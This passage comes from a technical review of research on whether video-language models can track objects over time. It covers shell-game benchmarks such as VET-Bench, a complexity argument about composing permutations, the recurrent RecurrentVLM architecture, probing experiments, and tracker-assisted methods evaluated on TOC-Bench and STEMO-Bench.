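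The team makes a similar argument about videos in which each frame shows only a quarter of the scene, in strips that together cover the whole picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% on the original videos to 8% on these, and the open models also fell to single digits. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder merges neighbouring frames in pairs but otherwise doesn't compare frames, so the team concludes that the necessary information is absent before the language model starts. This conclusion doesn't follow, because LLaVA-Video's encoder doesn't compare frames either, yet it preserves the positions from which a direction can be calculated. Qwen2.5-VL's language model can attend to all the strips, so its failure to combine them may also contribute to the low accuracy.

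Changing the video tests more directly whether it affects the output. The team gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a video with either a neutral question or a recipe followed by the question "What is the last action in the video?" They then replaced the video with a blank one and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-word probabilities for the real and blank videos, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The divergence was 4.27 with the neutral question and 0.48 with the recipe. With random noise instead of a blank video, the figures were 1.98 and 0.10.

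With the recipe in the prompt, the video therefore had little effect on the next word. This may be partly because of how the answer begins. If the model starts with "The last action is", the first word will be the same whatever the video shows. Comparing probabilities at the word that names the action would better measure how much the model relies on the video.

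## Can a model follow one object among lookalikes?

A model can tell which way a ball rolled by comparing the ball's first and last positions. This doesn't work in a shell game, where someone puts a ball under one of several identical cups, swaps the cups and asks where the ball is.

Suppose three identical cups stand at places 1, 2 and 3, with a ball under the cup at place 1. Swapping the cups at places 1 and 2 moves the ball to place 2. Swapping the cups at places 2 and 3 then moves it to place 3, and swapping those at places 1 and 3 brings it back to place 1. The last frame looks the same as if nobody had touched the cups.

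The order of the swaps matters too. Swapping places 2 and 3 first, then 1 and 2, then 1 and 3 leaves the ball at place 2. No single frame gives the answer, so the game tests whether a model can follow an individual object rather than recognize its category.

### An older test and its shortcuts

The Perception Test, a benchmark of filmed scenes, includes shell games. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) checked the 189 cup videos among the benchmark's 3,525 test videos. A model can solve some of them without following any object, because the cups are transparent or look different from each other or, in two videos, because someone lifts the cups at the end.

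Removing such videos left Liu and Lee with 107, and Gemini-3-Pro answered 36% of them correctly. On the 65 with exactly three cups and at least one swap, it answered 31% correctly, where guessing would give 33%. Liu and Lee contrast this with 80% "on the full dataset", but it is unclear whether that figure covers only the cup videos or the whole Perception Test, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. The 31% is informative without that comparison, although the small sample leaves a margin of about 11 points either way.

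Liu and Lee then built VET-Bench, which has 50 computer-generated cup videos and 50 videos of three face-down cards, one of them a queen. Each video has five two-second swaps. All the existing models they tested scored close to chance. With no swaps, most models were nearly perfect, but a single swap lowered their accuracy substantially. Even with two cups, the models did no better than guessing.

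In their written answers, several models said only that the cups moved around and returned to their original positions. Gemini-3-Pro listed the swaps one by one but got some wrong, and sometimes described swaps in videos that had none.

Missing frames could explain some of the failures, but they are not the main problem. Liu and Lee require each object to move less per frame than half the smallest distance between any two objects, so that it has only one plausible match in the next frame. They say one frame a second is enough for a two-second swap, but at that rate a cup moving to a neighbouring place covers about half the distance between the two places per frame, which breaks their condition. Even at eight frames a second, models that answered directly scored only 22% to 40% in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

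### Writing out the path

To fix this, Liu and Lee had the model write down the object's position at regular intervals in the video before answering. They used Molmo2, which its developers had trained extensively to track objects. When asked to track something, it writes a time and a pair of coordinates for every half second, so a 12-second video gives 25 positions. If the horizontal coordinate falls from 745 to 247 on a scale of 0 to 1,000, the object has ended up on the left.

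Molmo2 did not use this ability when asked an ordinary question. It simply answered "Left", and was right about as often as by guessing. Liu and Lee fine-tuned it on 300 text-only examples, each containing an artificial path and the matching answer, and its accuracy on VET-Bench rose to 91%. The training taught the model only to write a path first and read the answer off its end, so it must already have been able to follow a card. The remaining errors usually came from a jump in the path, where the model had switched to a different card or cup.

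Writing intermediate steps also helps some newer commercial models. Ye and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol on the same videos with and without reasoning. It scored 30% on cups and 26% on cards when it answered directly, and 84% and 92% with reasoning. This is good evidence that the extra steps matter, because the model is the same in both cases. Even with reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 34% on cup videos with 16 swaps, though it scored 96% on cups and 100% on cards in the five-swap videos.

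### What the complexity argument proves

Liu and Lee also offer a theoretical reason why direct answers fail. The movement between two frames is a permutation, a rule that gives each object's next place. To follow the objects through a video, a model has to compose all these permutations in the right order.

They prove that deciding whether every object in a video ends up where it started is NC¹-complete when the video can be any length and the number of objects is fixed at five or more. NC¹ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. "Complete" means that the problem is in this class and is as hard as any other problem in it.

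The first half of the proof shows that the problem is in NC¹. If objects move only a little between frames and stay far enough apart, each has exactly one match in the next frame, which gives a permutation for every pair of neighbouring frames. A circuit can then combine the permutations in pairs. Eight permutations become four, then two, then one, so doubling the length of the video adds only one round.

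The second half relies on Barrington's 1989 result that composing permutations of five objects is NC¹-complete. Liu and Lee turn any list of swaps between neighbours into a video where, at each swap, one object passes above the other. Anything that could solve every such video could therefore solve Barrington's problem.

Earlier theoretical work showed that circuits in the class TC⁰ can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers. These circuits have a fixed depth and gates that can count how many of their inputs are on. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is strictly smaller than NC¹, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-object problem for videos of every length in a single pass. A model can avoid this limit by writing out steps, because each token it writes becomes input for the next and adds another round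 of computation.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover three cups

The theorem needs at least five objects, and VET-Bench has three. Liu and Lee acknowledge that smaller numbers may allow shortcuts, and for three cups there is a simple one. If the ball is at place $x$ and a swap exchanges places $a$ and $b$, the ball's new place is

$$x' \equiv a + b - x \pmod 3$$

where a remainder of 0 stands for place 3. If the ball is at $a$, this gives $b$, and if it is at the place not involved in the swap, it stays there. Applying the rule repeatedly gives an alternating sum. With $s_i$ for the sum of the two places in swap $i$, the ball's place after $n$ swaps is

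$$x_n \equiv s_n - s_{n-1} + s_{n-2} - \dots \pm x_0 \pmod 3$$

In the example at the start of this section, the sums are 3, 5 and 4, and the ball starts at place 1. The result is 4 − 5 + 3 − 1 = 1, which is correct. A circuit can compute such a sum without going one swap at a time, so a fixed depth is enough for three cups, however many swaps there are.

The theorem also doesn't rule out tracking more cups in short games, since it concerns videos of unlimited length. Combining permutations in pairs takes three rounds for five swaps and six rounds for 50, and most language models have far more layers than that. So fixed depth alone can't explain why models failed on three cups and five swaps.

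A more plausible explanation is that the game is hard to learn. In the two-cup game, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. A model that misses one swap gets the opposite answer, so training gives almost no reward for partial progress. Liu and Lee trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 500 cup videos to answer directly, and its accuracy was still at chance after 60 passes through them. They conclude that VLMs can't learn the game from direct answers "even with sufficient training", but 500 videos is a small number for such a claim.

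### Carrying the position forward inside a layer

Ye and colleagues later trained an ordinary VLM, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer with a single token, and it scored 100% on both VET-Bench tasks. Besides using a different model, they trained it for 5,000 steps with four videos per step, and required it to name the ball's current position after every pair of frames during training. This last requirement seems crucial, because their own modified model stayed at chance when they trained it without that step. The model may need to be taught the intermediate positions, even though it doesn't need to write them down when it answers.

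The fine-tuned model still failed on longer games. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the way information moves through a transformer. An ordinary attention layer computes keys and values from its input, so a later frame can use layer 4's output for an earlier frame only in layer 5 or above. If the model updates the ball's position one swap at a time, each update has to happen in a higher layer than the last, and a long enough game needs more layers than the model has.

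Their alternative, RecurrentVLM, computes the keys and values of past frames from the layer's own output:

$$k_j = W_K\,\text{norm}(z_j) \quad \text{instead of} \quad k_j = W_K\,\text{norm}(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ and $z_j$ are the layer's input and output at token $j$ of an earlier pair of frames, "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size, and $W_K$ is the layer's usual key matrix. The values change in the same way. Layer 4 can now use its own previous result, so the number of updates can grow with the video's length.

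| Test | Longest game of that type in training | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B (%) | RecurrentVLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VET-Bench, 5 swaps | 8 swaps | 100 | 100 |
| MET-Bench, 10 swaps | 30 swaps | 91.6 | 99.6 |
| Cup videos, 16 swaps | 8 swaps | 37 | 91 |
| Shell games, 50 swaps | 30 swaps | 38 | 99 |

The 50-swap games come from MET-Bench, another shell-game benchmark, which shows one image per swap, so the model doesn't have to follow continuous movement. The 16-swap videos are therefore the better test of tracking. RecurrentVLM's accuracy was 84% on shell games with 100 swaps.

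The team concludes that VLMs lack updates over time, not data. The results support this for games longer than those in training, but the amount of data also matters. In a separate experiment with 3 or 5 cups and up to three balls, the team trained both models only on shell games, using twice as many as before. The ordinary model then answered at least 90% correctly at 30 swaps, where the earlier version had been near chance. At 50 swaps it fell to between 20% and 44%, while RecurrentVLM scored between 87% and 100%.

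Recurrence can also lower accuracy. After both models were fine-tuned on the Perception Test, RecurrentVLM scored 76.7% overall and the ordinary model 78.5%. RecurrentVLM did 5.8 points better on questions about adversarial actions, which concern the state after an action, but 7.7 points worse on questions about the order of events. Ye and colleagues suggest that the layer keeps the latest state but loses earlier details.

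### Where the ball's position is held

These two models also give some direct evidence about where a model holds the position of an object it can't see. Ye and colleagues ran shell games of 100 swaps and trained linear probes to read the ball's position from every layer after each swap. They used the first 30 swaps for training and tested the probes on all 100.

Qwen3.5-4B has only eight attention layers, which alternate with groups of layers that carry a running summary instead. In the ordinary fine-tuned model, the first layer from which a probe could read the ball's place moved up by about one attention layer for every two swaps. After about ten swaps, a probe could no longer read it from any layer. This fits the explanation that each update happens at a higher layer than the last. But the ten-swap limit can't be a fixed property of the design, because the same design handled 30 swaps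 after more training on shell games.

After the fourth attention layer in RecurrentVLM, the probe could identify the ball's position throughout the game, with about 95% accuracy on average and 87% over the last ten swaps. The team then probed three points inside that layer in games of 50 swaps.

| Point in the fourth attention layer | Current swap (%) | Ball's previous place (%) | Ball's new place (%) |
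|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 100 | 37 | 38 |
| After attention | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| After the feed-forward part | 100 | 100 | 99 |

According to Ye and colleagues, attention fetches the ball's previous place and the feed-forward part computes the new one. The table clearly shows the first step, but the second is less clear because a probe could already read the new place 95% of the time before the feed-forward part had run. Earlier in training, the probe's accuracy was 63% before the feed-forward part and 80% after it, so that part may have contributed more then.

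Interventions confirm that the model uses this information. Copying the stored keys and values from one game into another midway switched 98% of the later answers to those of the first game. Copying only those for the most recent pair of frames (or, in these games, the most recent image) switched 83%, while copying the running summaries from the other layers switched none. Turning off recurrence in the fourth attention layer alone lowered accuracy on swaps 31–50 to 37.7%, close to chance.

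This evidence is unusually complete, since probes and interventions point to the same layer. But it comes from a model that the team had redesigned and trained for the purpose. It doesn't show that an unmodified Video-LLM stores anything similar, and most open Video-LLMs can't play the game at all.

A similar test on an ordinary model that succeeds could use two videos with the same shuffle. The ball goes under the left cup in video A and under the right cup in video B. Once the cups are down, the remaining frames are identical in both videos. If the encoder processes each frame separately, any difference between the two videos' visual tokens for those frames must have come from earlier frames through cross-frame attention.

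The researcher would copy the cups' tokens from one frame midway through B into the same frame of A, and stop all later positions from attending to anything before that frame, so that the model couldn't work out the answer again from the opening. If the copied tokens identify the cup with the ball, the model's answer should be where that cup ends up after the remaining swaps. If they only record where the ball was at that moment, the answer should be that place. Copying background tokens instead would be a control. In a model like Qwen3.5-4B, the researcher would also have to replace the running summaries, which could carry the ball's position past the blocked attention.

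### Leaving the tracking to another program

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask About the Right Moment*, used a separate program instead of the VLM to follow the cups. Their method, Track, Then Bind, uses SAM2.1, which can follow an outlined object through a video but can't identify which object a question is about.

1. The VLM reads the question and draws boxes around the cups.
2. SAM2.1 follows every cup and gives each one a number.
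3. The VLM looks at the numbered video and says which cup the ball is under just after it disappears.
4. The program reports in text where that cup ended up, and the VLM answers from the text without seeing the video again.

The VLM now has to bind the ball to a cup at only one moment. In the table, "real cup games" are the 107 filtered videos from the Perception Test.

| Model | VET-Bench cups (%) | VET-Bench cards (%) | Real cup games (%) |
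|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, direct answer | 32 | 38 | 35.5 |
| Molmo2, writing out the path | 92 | 90 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94 | 96 | 68.2 |
| GPT-6.1, with reasoning | 100 | 100 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with tracker | 100 | 100 | 52.3 |
| GPT-6.1 with tracker | 100 | 100 | 71.0 |

The best evidence about where open models fail comes from changing only the question. With the same numbered tracks, Qwen3-VL-8B was correct on every VET-Bench video when asked which cup the ball was under right after it was hidden, but scored 28% on cups and 36% on cards when asked for the final position. The model can evidently identify the cup that covers the ball but can't track that cup through the shuffle, even with a number drawn on it.

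In another test, when Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the correct facts in text along with the video, its accuracy on the cup videos fell from 100% to 38%. Its answers apparently followed its misreading of the video rather than the text, the reverse of cases where a prompt overrides what the video shows.

Real cup games remain much harder. Of the 52 mistakes that Qwen3-VL-8B made with the tracker, 38 came from choosing the wrong cup at the start or from problems with the tracks, such as losing one of the other cups. Another seven came from confusing the viewer's left with the left of the person in the video. Molmo2 was no better than chance on the real games, so learning to write out a path on one kind of video did not carry over to another.

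GPT-6.1 can play these games without a separate tracker, and adding one lowered its accuracy by more than 21 points. Because the real videos might have been in its training data, Yang and colleagues also tested it on copies flipped left to right, and it still answered 91.3% correctly. Its internals are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it follows the cups in its visual tokens or in the text of its reasoning.

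### Objects that disappear and return in ordinary videos

Shell games are artificial, and most objects in ordinary videos differ in some visible way. *TOC-Bench* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,323 questions about objects in 1,951 real videos, such as how often an apple comes back into view or whether something left the frame or was only covered. The team generated questions from a tracker's record of each object, then removed those that a model could answer from the text alone, from one frame or from shuffled frames. People checked a sample of 3,000 of the remaining 17,900 questions and kept 2,323.

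People answered 89.3% of the questions correctly, while the best model, GPT-5.5, answered 47.1%. Guessing would give about 30%. GPT-5.5's lowest score was 18.3%, on counting events, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the gap between people and models may arise because most models received 32 frames from videos that last 29 seconds on average, so an object could vanish and return between two frames.

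One category tests individual identity directly: the model must say whether an object that reappears is "the same one" or "a different one". GPT-5.5 scored 91.3%, but the category is a poor test. The percentages imply that it has only 23 questions. A model that received a single frame scored 87%, five other models scored 100%, and Video-ChatGPT scored 0%. Models could easily get such extreme scores if nearly all the questions had the same correct answer and each model stuck to one option.

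Most of the other questions don't involve lookalikes. Yang and colleagues found that almost none of them required their method to pick out one object among several candidates. TOC-Bench is therefore better evidence about whether models keep a record of events than about whether they can tell two similar objects apart.

A model can also answer correctly without following the object. To detect this, *Tracking the Truth* (Cao, Le and colleagues, 2026) splits each question into smaller ones about the facts it depends on. One main question is whether the player in the red shirt, number 66, passes to number 27 before number 27 scores. The smaller questions are whether number 66 wears red, whether 66 passes to 27 and whether 27 scores. The paper's benchmark, STEMO-Bench, has 977 main questions and 2,516 smaller ones about 88 videos, which last three minutes on average.

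Their consistency score measures how many of the smaller questions a model got right when it had also answered the main question correctly.

| Model | State changes (%) | Identity tracking (%) | Sequences of actions (%) | Interactions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.1 | 59.5 | 71.2 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, with reasoning | 76.2 | 64.1 | 77.5 | 70.0 |
| STEMO-Track, using Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3 | 78.4 | 84.1 | 79.5 |

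Identity tracking is the weakest category for all three models. Even when Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right final answer to a tracking question, it got about four in ten of the smaller questions about supporting facts wrong. Some of those final answers were probably guesses or based on a few informative frames. But a model may also get a smaller question wrong because of its wording, so the score doesn't measure exactly how often models guess or rely on a few frames.

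STEMO-Track, the team's own system, records each object's states in 15-second pieces of video, links the records and then answers questions from them. It raised accuracy on the main questions from 48.7% for Gemini 3 Flash alone to 77.1%. Like the numbered cups, these records keep an object's identity outside the model's visual tokens. The task is easier than tracking identical cups in one respect, because a model that loses track of a player can find him again by his shirt number.
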